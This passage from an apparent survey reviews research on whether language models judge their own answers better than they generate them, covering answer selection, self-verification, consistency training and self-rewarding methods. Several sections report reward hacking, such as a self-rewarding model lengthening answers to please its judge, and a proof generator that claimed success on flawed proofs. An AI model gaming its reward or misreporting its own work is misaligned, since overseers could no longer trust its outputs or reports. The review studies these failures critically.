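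Majority voting more than doubled accuracy without using any validator verdicts. Most of that gain probably comes from removing the randomness of sampling, since the same model scored 21.4% with sampling and 42.3% with greedy decoding on a separate set of problems. A validator that improves on a single sampled answer may therefore do no better than greedy decoding or majority voting.

### Coverage without selection

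Coverage, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the samples, is the highest accuracy any selection method can reach. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), coverage on mathematics problems eventually exceeded 95%, but majority voting and selection by a trained verifier stopped improving at around 100 samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Iyengar reports coverage of 98% and majority-vote accuracy of about 43%.

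With best-of-N selection, drawing more samples can lead to worse choices. This method chooses the highest-scoring answer, and a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the validator badly overrates. Rejection sampling doesn't have this problem, because Iyengar's formula never decreases as N grows.

For example, suppose 50% of a model's answers are right and score 8 out of 10, 49% are wrong and score 5, and 1% are wrong but score 10. Best-of-N selection succeeds if the sample contains a right answer and no wrong answer that scores 10. The probability of this is 0.99^N − 0.49^N, which rises from 50% for one answer to 93% for six, then falls to 37% for 100. Iyengar shows that, in general, accuracy approaches the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores as N grows. That share can be low even if the validator's scores are usually sensible.

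In rejection sampling, similarly, an answer that the validator accepts only after many rejections is less likely to be right. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model answers the easy ones correctly half the time and the hard ones never. The validator accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts on the first attempt, 73% are right. Of those it first accepts on the tenth attempt, only 5% are right, because nearly all the questions that reach a tenth attempt are hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in practice, with accepted answers more often wrong on questions that had needed more attempts.

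### Choosing compared with picking at random

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models choose among their own answers any better than chance. They had 14 models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write several answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. Each model then saw its answers together in one prompt and chose the best. The measure is

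difference = average score of the chosen answers − average score of answers picked at random

Both scores come from the same candidates, so this comparison is fairer than one between free answers and a dataset's multiple-choice options. The average difference was −0.8 points on GSM8K, −1.0 on trivia and +0.1 on questions that invite common misconceptions. On MT-Bench, which covers general instructions and has a ten-point scale, it was −0.06.

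Jiang and colleagues tested whether models choose among their own answers better than random picking does. They report no statistically significant improvement in 54 of 56 tests, though the count should probably be 53 of 55 because GPT-4 was not tested on MT-Bench. The exceptions were Llama-2-70B and GPT-3.5 on trivia, with gains of 3.2 and 2.1 points.

Failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't show that it is true, because the test may have had too little data to detect a real difference. Llama-2-70B's 2.2-point gain on GSM8K was not significant (p = 0.12), although it was slightly larger than GPT-3.5's significant gain on trivia. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, the trivia set has 17,944, and MT-Bench has only 160.

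Together, the results suggest a small advantage for stronger models. Jiang and colleagues single out four of the strongest, which chose better than chance in 14 of their 15 tests. That would be very unlikely if choosing made no difference, although the tests share questions and so aren't independent. Strong models also had less to gain. GPT-4's answers on GSM8K were 93.6% right, so it must often have chosen among answers that were all correct.

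Better prompts did little to help the Llama 2 chat models choose among their own answers. The models did better when Jiang and colleagues made the wrong answers more obvious by replacing wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions, and by multiplying or dividing wrong GSM8K answers by 100. The models could therefore do the task in principle, but had trouble telling right answers from their own plausible mistakes.

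Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, which learned mainly by filling in missing passages rather than predicting text from left to right, did better. They gained 4 to 6 points on trivia and on the questions about misconceptions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that left-to-right training may favor generation over judgment. But the evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only two models, and their training data also differs from that of the others.

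Using a similar measure, Saunders and colleagues found a clearer advantage for judging, but they had trained their models to judge, whereas Jiang and colleagues gave theirs only a prompt and a few examples.

### How the gap changes with the size of the model

Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They define the generation-verification gap between a generator f and a verifier g as

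gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's verdicts) − J(f)

Here J is the average quality of the answers. A filter gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0, but the weights can also rise gradually with the verifier's score. The same model can serve as both f and g.

An accurate generator leaves little room for improvement, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which averages the following over all questions:

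relative gap = (quality after reweighting − quality before) / (highest possible quality − quality before)

In the earlier example, the gap is 0.16 and the relative gap is 0.16 / 0.70 ≈ 0.23.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from base models of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. With nearly every method of checking, the smallest models had no positive gap on mathematics problems. When the verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. They propose that it is linear in the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase would add about the same improvement. The absolute gap showed no such trend. It widened with stronger verifiers but narrowed with stronger generators, whose errors are harder to detect.

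A task can be easy to check in theory but still too hard for a model to check. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, filtering Qwen-2-72B's answers by its own verdicts raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, Qwen-2-72B's gap was 2.1 to 2.5 points for three ways of checking, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. Jiang and colleagues measured gains of about 1 point for the similarly large Llama-3-70B. Song and colleagues reported results for the filtering thresholds that worked best, which may have slightly inflated their gaps. Both studies found that small models gain little or nothing.

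The trend may not continue in reasoning models. Lu and colleagues tested 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained from their own verdicts, but the stronger Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing. They suggest that these stronger models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of the older models' answers. These phrases fit the explanation but don't prove that the models checked anything.

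Models gained most when a model from another family judged their answers, and Lu and colleagues recommend verifiers that "think differently" from the generator. Part of this advantage may arise because a strong model's own answers leave it little to improve, whereas the average for other families includes answers from much weaker generators. Verifiers were also more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own, which is better evidence for the recommendation.

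### Comparing pairs and combining judges

A model may be better at judging its own answers than its scores for single answers suggest. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem for which a model gave 12 of its 16 solutions the top score of 10, although only four were correct. When so many solutions tie, the scores can't be used to separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

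Singh and colleagues instead have the model rate two of its answers in the same prompt. Clear wins count for more than narrow ones, and the program spends most of its comparisons on answers with similar records so far. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 software bugs and judged them from the bug description and the patches alone. The first patch fixed 26.3% of the bugs, the patch with the highest single score fixed 28.3%, and the winner of the paired comparisons fixed 33.3%. Comparing pairs can take more calls to the model, but it also did better on programming tasks when both methods used the same number of calls. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B reached about 45% with pairs and 33% with single scores. So a model can be able to tell which of its answers is better even when its single scores don't show it.

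Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose nine judges vote, and each independently has a 60% chance of accepting a certain wrong answer. The majority will accept it 73% of the time. If each judge has a 40% chance, the majority will accept it only 27% of the time. A majority vote therefore makes an error more common if each judge has more than a 50% chance of making it, and less common if the chance is below 50%.

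Iyengar found both effects when eight language models judged answers by Llama-3.1-70B. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. This slightly lowered t/f, and the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. On the science questions in GPQA, nine verdicts reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved results by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

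*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduces Weaver, which combines the scores of many imperfect verifiers. In Iyengar's analysis, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86 to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the language-model judges. On GPQA, however, it gave about 43%, worse than a single verdict (46 to 49%).

### Trained verifiers and outside checks

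Most systems that select answers don't rely on a model's untrained judgment. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and trained verifiers to predict whether a model's solutions were correct. According to OpenAI, the researchers generated 100 solutions to each new problem and kept the one the verifier ranked highest.

Verifiers of this kind are discriminative, which means that they output only a score. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, as the survey *Trust but Verify!* (2025) explains. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, trained one in four steps:

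1. Llama-3.1-8B wrote solutions to problems with known answers.
2. GPT-4o, which could see the reference solutions, wrote a step-by-step check of each one.
3. The researchers kept only checks with correct verdicts, and balanced "yes" and "no".
4. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to write such checks.

To score a new solution, this verifier writes several checks, and the program averages the probability of "yes" after each.

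A trained verifier can recognise right answers that a vote would miss. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), majority voting chose wrongly in 24.7% of cases on Countdown, a number puzzle, even though every sample of answers included a right one. A trained verifier reduced this to 3.1%. Such results are weak evidence on whether a generator has judgment it does not use, because the verifier has learned from an answer key. The verifier of Singhi and colleagues also learned from a stronger model.

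An outside check doesn't depend on a model's judgment. A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs, so selection succeeds whenever at least one of the samples is valid, provided that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

Software tests are less reliable, because a faulty program can pass them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues that such errors limit what repeated sampling can achieve. The problem is worse with stronger generators. Iyengar used a stricter set of tests to identify wrong programs on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Of these wrong programs, 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's and 31% of GPT-4o's had passed the original tests.

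### When judging is worth its compute

Checking an answer can cost more than writing it. If a program draws S solutions and a generative verifier writes V checks of each, the cost in units of one solution is

C = S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Singhi and colleagues allowed their trained verifier twice the length of a solution, so λ was 2. Eight solutions with 32 checks each then cost 8 × 65 = 520 units, enough for a majority vote among 520 solutions.

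When both methods had the same small amount of compute, voting was more accurate than verification. On MATH, the trained verifier needed eight times as much compute as voting to match its accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. The comparison used only 128 problems, so this gain amounts to five problems at most. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so verification eventually overtook it. Verification helped more on hard problems, where right answers are more likely to be in the minority. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, it was almost twice as accurate as voting but used 256 times as much compute.

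Without training, the verifier needed up to 16 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. A discriminative verifier needs even less compute because it processes each answer only once, whereas a generative verifier writes a long text for every check (*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, 2025).

But a low-compute method can still involve a large verifier. In one configuration of *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), a verifier with 7 billion parameters judges the answers of a generator with 3 billion. The paper estimates that the verifier would account for 8 of every 11 units of compute, even if its two parts shared most of their work. A developer can avoid using this compute on every question by training the generator on previously selected answers, as *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) does.

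## Training a model on its own verdicts

Selecting among several answers takes extra compute for every question. A model trained on its own verdicts may instead give a better answer the first time. Researchers do this training either to make the model's answers and verdicts agree or to improve its answers by using the verdicts as a reward. Agreement alone doesn't guarantee better answers, because the model can also reach it by learning to judge its wrong answers as correct.

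### Keeping the pairs that agree

Li and colleagues proposed a method that needs no answer key, which they call consistency fine-tuning:

1. The model answers a set of questions and then judges its answers.
2. A program keeps only the pairs in which answer and verdict agree.
3. The researchers train the original model to reproduce the answers and verdicts in these pairs.
4. The trained model produces a new set of agreeing pairs, and the researchers train the original model on those instead.

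Training minimises a loss, which here is low when the model gives both halves of an agreeing pair a high probability:

loss = −log P(answer | generator query) − log P(verdict | validator query)

As in answer selection, the filter can raise accuracy if the validator accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

The table shows the results for Alpaca-30B. The averages for the two roles come from the published scores on the six tasks.

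| % | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, average | 65.1 | 85.9 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| Generator's score, average | 63.9 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 73.9 |
| Validator's accuracy, average | 79.9 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| Arithmetic: consistency | 62.9 | 82.6 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
| Arithmetic: generator | 66.8 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 72.7 |
| Arithmetic: validator | 74.3 | 86.9 | 85.4 | 82.9 |
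| Plan arithmetic: consistency | 71.2 | 82.4 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| Plan arithmetic: generator | 44.1 | 63.1 | 62.5 | 47.5 |

(The paper's abstract reports a rise from 60% to 93%. The 60% comes from a test without written working on the arithmetic tasks, and the 93% from the second round.)

The filter was essential, since training on all pairs, including the contradictory ones, left consistency at 63.4%. Most of the accuracy gain came in the first round. After that, consistency kept rising while the generator barely improved and then got worse.

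The later rounds seem to have taught the model to accept its own mistakes. In arithmetic, about half of the requests were for right answers and half for wrong ones. To reach 96.5% consistency, the model must have accepted at least 93% of the answers it gave when asked for right ones, even if it was perfectly consistent on the other half. Only 72.7% of those answers were right, so at least 20.3% were wrong answers that it accepted. That is about three quarters of its mistakes, assuming both scores come from similar questions.

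The same calculation for plan arithmetic gives 89%, but that figure may reflect a loophole. The validator would accept a true equation with two changed numbers, although the generator was allowed to change only one.

A smaller model benefited less from becoming more consistent. On style transfer, Alpaca-7B's consistency rose from 60.7% to 82.2%, but its score as a generator fell from 61.2% to 59.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's initial answers and verdicts were too poor for the filter to produce good training data.

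### Fitting verdicts to generation probabilities

RankAlign, which Rodriguez and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains the validator to rank answers in the same order as the generator. It uses two question–answer pairs whose generation probabilities clearly differ:

loss = −log σ(β × [log P(yes | w) − log P(yes | l)])

Here w is the validator query about the answer with the higher generation probability, and l is the query about the other answer. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between their log-probabilities of "yes" into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how sensitive the loss is to that difference. If β is 1 and the log-probabilities are −0.2 for w and −1.2 for l, the loss is 0.31. If the two values are swapped, the loss is 1.31.

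The correlation between the two roles rose on every task, but often at a high cost. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B in the first version of the paper (April 2025):

| Before → after RankAlign | Correlation | Mean reciprocal rank of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 0.764 → 0.942 | 0.194 → 0.221 |
| Word substitution | 0.584 → 0.766 | 0.179 → almost 0 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.061 → 0.600 | 0.790 → 0.529 |
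| Trivia | 0.194 → 0.568 | 0.528 → 0.096 |

The reciprocal rank is 1 if the right answer is the generator's most likely one, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The final trivia score, 0.096, is about what the generator would get if every right answer ranked tenth. The loss contains only the probability of "yes" in reply to validator queries, yet training damaged the generator, because both roles use the same network. The validator also got worse, accepting 39.8% of the right trivia answers instead of 63.7%. The Llama generators changed little on trivia and last words, so the damage depends on the model.

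RankAlign also trains the validator to judge common phrases as more likely to be correct. If the generator is more likely to write "heart attack" than "myocardial infarction", the loss pushes the validator to be more confident in "heart attack", although both are right.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the generator to follow the validator's ranking. The correlation on trivia rose only to 0.299, and the mean reciprocal rank fell to 0.170. They suspect that the validator's ranking contains too little information to correct the generator's. The method also compared answers to different questions, which was probably another problem. If a question has seven right answers, the generator will often give each of them a lower probability than it gives the only right answer to another question, even if the validator is equally sure of both.

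### Fitting generation probabilities to verdicts

FLORA, a method that Rodriguez and colleagues published in 2026, compares only answers to the same question and applies their frequency correction. Its main loss is

loss = −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)), where s(y) = log P(y | question) − log P(y | comparison prompt)

The validator rates y⁺ higher than y⁻, and the loss trains the generator to do the same. The comparison prompt either asks for a wrong answer or contains no question.

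FLORA also uses an answer key where one is available. Additional losses train the generator to write answers labelled correct and the validator to give correct verdicts. FLORA drops any pair that would make a wrong answer more likely or a correct one less likely, which keeps the generator from learning some of the validator's errors.

The table gives the percent chance that the generator scores a right answer above a wrong one, followed by the generator's correlation with the validator. All rows include a frequency correction at test time.

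| | Instructions, Gemma-2-9B | Python, Gemma-4-31B | Python, Qwen-3.5-9B | Categories, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2; 0.355 | 72.9; 0.224 | 65.7; 0.304 | 81.2; 0.480 |
| Labels only | 74.4; 0.295 | 84.5; 0.285 | 94.1; 0.563 | 88.1; 0.640 |
| RankAlign | 74.9; 0.299 | 86.9; 0.409 | 90.2; 0.695 | 91.6; 0.752 |
| FLORA, wrong-answer prompt | 60.8; 0.344 | 94.2; 0.763 | 88.9; 0.685 | 92.3; 0.722 |
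| FLORA, no question | 85.1; 0.628 | 92.2; 0.668 | 83.2; 0.589 | 92.5; 0.738 |

At its best, FLORA raised the correlation by 0.27 more than the next-best method, and ranking accuracy by 7.3 points more. The correlation gain occurred on both instructions and Python with the Gemma models, and the accuracy gain only on Python. A poorly chosen comparison prompt can undo the benefit. On instructions, the wrong-answer version ranked answers far worse than the untrained model did.

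Labels account for much of the improvement in Python. For Gemma-4-31B, training on labels alone gained 11.6 of the 21.3 points. For Qwen, training on labels alone did better than either version of FLORA, so adding the validator's preferences made the generator worse at ranking. Validator accuracy held steady or rose in every setting Rodriguez and colleagues report, but the validator was also trained on the labels.

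These scores measure how well the generator ranks answers that the researchers supplied. Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that FLORA improves the answer a model produces under greedy decoding. A right answer can move above many wrong ones in the ranking without becoming the most likely.

### Using verdicts as rewards

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set out to improve the answers themselves. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model had written the judging examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores matched human rankings. They then repeated the following steps:

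1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model being trained writes four answers to each prompt.
3. It scores each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and a program averages the scores.
4. The program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drops the prompt if they tie.
5. The researchers train the model to prefer the winner, and the new model starts the next round.

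For the last step they used direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P_new(w) / P_old(w)) − log(P_new(l) / P_old(l))])

The loss falls as training raises the probability of the winner w by a larger factor from its starting value than that of the loser l. Training on good answers alone did not help, so pairing winners with losers seems to matter.

| | Model 1, before self-rewarding | Model 2 | Model 3 |
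|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, % | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Agreement with human rankings, % | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K, % right | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Natural Questions, % right | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, doubled, but so did the length of the answers. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the model may partly have learned to write longer ones. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models' answers, although people can favor long answers too. The model became slightly less accurate on grade-school mathematics and factual questions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

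The model's verdicts improved much less than its answers. Training on judging examples selected with human rankings had already raised the verdicts' agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding added only 3 percentage points. If the answers change faster than the judge improves, the model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, a problem known as reward hacking.

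Meta-Rewarding, a later method described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), therefore trains the judge as well. The same model writes answers, judges them and then, as a "meta-judge", evaluates its own judgments. The model is trained with DPO on preference pairs of both answers and judgments. The method also explicitly corrects for length. But a meta-judge that shares the judge's misconceptions will approve the same mistakes, so it does not replace outside evidence of correctness.

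Self-rewarding can also run out of useful comparisons. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that winning and losing answers grow more alike in the model's internal representations with each round. DPO learns from the difference between them, so the training signal weakens. The paper proposes taking the losing answers from the original model to keep the difference large. This could prolong training, but learning to prefer new answers over old, weak ones doesn't teach the model which of two good answers is right.

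### Sharpening what the model already prefers

Self-rewarding adds no outside information about which answers are right. In 2024, Audrey Huang and colleagues described how it could still help through "sharpening", in which training moves probability toward answers that the model already rates highly. After training, the model may need only one sample to produce an answer that might previously have taken many samples and verdicts to find.

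*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple case in which the reward is the answer's log-probability under the current model:

r(y) = log P_t(y | x)

Suppose training balances this reward against the usual penalty for moving away from the current model. The best solution then raises each answer's probability to a power k and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P_(t+1)(y | x) ∝ P_t(y | x)^k, with k > 1

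With k = 2, a right answer that starts at 60% probability against a single wrong alternative rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, while one that starts at 40% falls to 31%, 16% and 4%. Sharpening therefore helps on questions where the model already favors the right answer and hurts on the others. Karan and Du's sampling method similarly makes likely answers more likely, but without training.

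The loss of variety also makes later selection harder. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, ten samples have a 99% chance of including it at least once. After the three rounds, that chance falls to 32%. Even if both answers are right, as when each names a noble gas, the model comes to give one of them almost every time.

Verdicts can be a better training signal than log-probabilities, because a validator may rate a right answer higher than the generator's first choice when the generator ranks it second. But they can also reinforce an error that both roles share. Suppose a right and a wrong answer start out equally likely, and the validator accepts the right one 60% of the time and the wrong one 90% of the time. If each round trains the model to produce each answer in proportion to its share of the accepted answers, the right answer's share falls from 50% to 40%, then 31%,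 then 23%. This can happen even if the validator's average accuracy on other questions is high.

### A trained verifier for proofs

Proofs are a hard case for self-training, because a right final result can rest on faulty reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first used human judgments to train a verifier. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier wrote a list of problems and a score s′, and its reward for the score depended on the distance from the mathematicians' score s:

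R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Under this reward alone, a verifier could give a bad proof the right score and invent the faults that supposedly justified it. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier, again from human scores, to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy, though the same meta-verifier rated the quality.

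The researchers then trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward to include the assessment:

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The self-assessment gets full marks only if its score matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier finds its analysis sound. A fatally flawed proof receives 0 if the model claims it is perfect and 0.24 if the model describes its flaws accurately. A complete proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. Training therefore rewards the model for admitting flaws, and rewards it much more for fixing them.

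As the generator improved, it made errors that a single check could miss. For each new proof, the researchers had the verifier write many analyses and the meta-verifier check any reported faults. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it if enough of the analyses giving that score passed the check, and a score of 1 if no analysis found a genuine fault. The program set aside unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues found that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

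The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own verdicts. The model used a great deal of compute. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The scores show that the whole system works, but not how much the reward for honest self-assessment contributed.

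A more direct test of self-assessment used 31 problems from the Olympiad's 2024 shortlist. The model made 32 separate attempts at each problem and chose the proof it had scored highest. The final verifier rated the chosen proofs significantly higher than the average attempt. This is weaker evidence than the mathematicians' grades, because the generator had learned to imitate such a verifier. But the grades also support the model's self-assessment, since it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs on problems it did not fully solve.

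### What training reveals about the cause of a gap

Closing the gap through training doesn't show what caused it. Generation and validation may have drawn on the same knowledge through differently biased queries, or on separate knowledge that training then connected. In both cases, the model's outputs and judgments would agree more often afterwards.

Tests on unfamiliar material are more informative. After RankAlign training on the category task, Gemma-2-2B's correlation rose from 0.759 to 0.933 on words that had not appeared in training, so the model had not just memorised verdicts. With one new pair of query wordings, the correlation rose by a similar amount, from 0.536 to 0.766, but ended much lower. But training on trivia lowered the same model's correlation on categories by 0.20. If training had removed a single general cause of inconsistency, the improvement should have carried over.

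Evidence on how one role affects the other is also mixed. In the self-rewarding experiment, verdicts improved slightly in rounds that added no new judging examples, which suggests that generating and judging share some ability. On word substitution, RankAlign made the validator slightly better at separating right from wrong answers (from 86.1% to 87.0% of pairs) but made the generator much worse at ranking right answers.

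In each round, Shao and colleagues started training the overconfident proof generator from a copy of the verifier. The generator therefore began with the ability to find flaws, yet it missed them when it assessed a proof it had just written. Training for better proofs may have weakened that ability, or the generator may have kept it without using it. Giving the generator its own proof in a separate query, with the verifier's instructions, would help distinguish these explanations.

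## Whether a model's judgment governs what it produces

The three explanations for a gap between producing and judging differ in what they predict for individual questions, and for verdicts that a researcher obtains while the model is still working:

| | Separate abilities | Artifact of wording or sampling | Judgment that does not govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question in both roles | Success in one role doesn't predict success in the other | Success in one role predicts success in the other once the formats match | The verdict is right on many questions where the output is wrong |
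| Matched formats, repeated sampling | The gap remains | The gap closes | The gap remains |
| Training one role | The other role stays the same | Removing a bias in one query closes the gap | Output can improve while verdicts stay the same |
| Verdict during generation | May be wrong or missing | Agrees with the likeliest output | Right and stable, but the output doesn't follow it |

Each of these cases assumes a single cause, but a real gap can have several. Most experiments test only one or two of the rows. Sieker and Zarrieß found that many models wrote words that they rejected as judges. These results are consistent with the last column, but nobody obtained a verdict from the models while they were writing.

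### Whether good generators are good judges

If writing and judging answers draw on the same ability, models that write better answers should also judge better. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models in each role, using GPT-4o's preferences as the standard for both. As generators, the models answered 500 demanding instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark, and GPT-4o compared each answer with one by an older GPT-4 model. As judges, the models saw such pairs and had to pick the answer GPT-4o had preferred.

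The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.971, where 1 means an identical order. With 15 models, swapping two separate pairs of models, each two places apart, would give this figure. On AlpacaEval, which has more open-ended instructions, the correlation was 0.839. Both figures exclude the more than half of answer pairs on which GPT-4o's preference changed when the answers swapped positions. With those pairs included, the correlations fall to 0.793 and 0.743.

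GPT-4o's preferences could account for part of this, since a model with similar preferences would both write and pick answers that GPT-4o prefers. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared judging scores with a ranking based on human votes, for 23 models. The correlation was 0.856 with GPT-4o as the standard for judging and 0.885 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But scores on a test of following precise formatting instructions, which involves no judging, correlated with the human ranking at 0.919. Much of the link is probably due to general ability, which improves both judging and answering. Liu and colleagues also warn that training a model as a judge could raise its judging score without improving its answers much.

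A ranking can't show whether any one model's judgments match its outputs. The two rankings could be identical even if every model rejected a fifth of its own right answers.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) looks at individual questions instead. Three models answered questions from 21 tasks. Eleven judge models, most of them larger, answered the same questions and judged the three models' answers, reasoning step by step in both roles. For each question, G records whether the judge's own answer was right, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the answer it judged was right.

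On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 88.8% as a judge on questions it had answered correctly and 32.7% on the others. This gap may not mean that knowing the answer helped, because F1 depends heavily on how many of the judged answers are right. A judge that accepts everything gets an F1 of 89% if 80% of the answers are right and 33% if 20% are. Questions that a large model can answer tend to be easy for small models too, so a gap like this can arise without any real judgment. Most of the judges did accept far too many answers.

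Lin and colleagues removed the influence of A with a partial correlation:

r(G, J given A) = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²) × (1 − r_JA²))

If G and J correlate at 0.4, for example, and each correlates with A at 0.5, the partial correlation between G and J controlling for A is 0.2. The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of a judge and a dataset, and never above 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to answer.

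That conclusion is too strong for the easy datasets. Suppose a judge can solve 98% of grade-school math problems and gives correct verdicts on 90%, all of which it can solve. The correlation between solving a problem and judging it correctly is then only 0.43, the highest those two rates allow. MMLU-Pro is a better test because it is harder. A judge that can answer 70% of the questions, always judges those correctly and guesses at random on the rest would show a correlation of 0.64. The measured values were between 0.13 and 0.29, so these judges often failed to use answers they could produce, as Oh and colleagues had found with trivia.

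The link grew much stronger when Lin and colleagues put the judge's own answer into the judging prompt as a reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. Some of this increase is expected, because the judge's verdict now depends on whether its own answer is correct. A judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct one. On MMLU-Pro, the references improved verdicts only for models that had answered more than half of the questions correctly. Those models already had the information needed for a better verdict but did not use it under the ordinary prompt, which counts against the view that answering and judging are fully separate abilities.

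Behavior can't show whether a model uses the same internal representations to generate answers and to judge them. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that small models that are weak at generation still have strong signals of answer quality in their internal states, which a probe can read. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) compares a probe with the model's stated judgment of whether a document is relevant to a search query. The two differed, and the probe did better for models whose stated judgments leaned heavily toward "relevant". A stated judgment is therefore also an output, and like an answer, it can misrepresent what the model has computed.

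No known study has directly tested whether a model represents correctness the same way when it judges answers as when it writes them. One test would be to train a probe on the model's internal states during judging, then apply it during writing. If the probe still predicted which answers were right, and did so better than visible features of the text, that would be good evidence of a shared representation.

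### Working out the best action and choosing another

Decision problems offer a more direct test, because a model can write down what it should do and then immediately act. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Gemma2-27B, an open model from 2024, play a game with several colored buttons. Each press gives a random reward whose average depends on the button, and the player tries to get the highest total over 50 moves. A good player has to balance pressing the best button so far against learning about the others.

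A well-known rule called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", gives each button a value and presses the one with the highest. A standard version is

value = average reward so far + c × √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of moves so far, n is how often the player has pressed this button, and c sets how much to explore. With c = 1 and t = 20, a button that has paid 0.5 on average over 12 presses has a value of 1.0. One that has paid 0.3 over two presses has a value of about 1.5, so the rule chooses it. An untried button has an infinite value, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

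The model had to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the values and then act on them. It played 64 games, or 3,200 moves. In 87% of cases its calculation identified the right button, but Schmied and colleagues report that it then pressed that button only 21% of the time, and made a "greedy" choice 58% of the time. (These may be shares of all moves rather than of the correct calculations, and the paper's introduction gives 64% for greedy choices. On either reading, the model followed no more than about a quarter of its correct calculations.)

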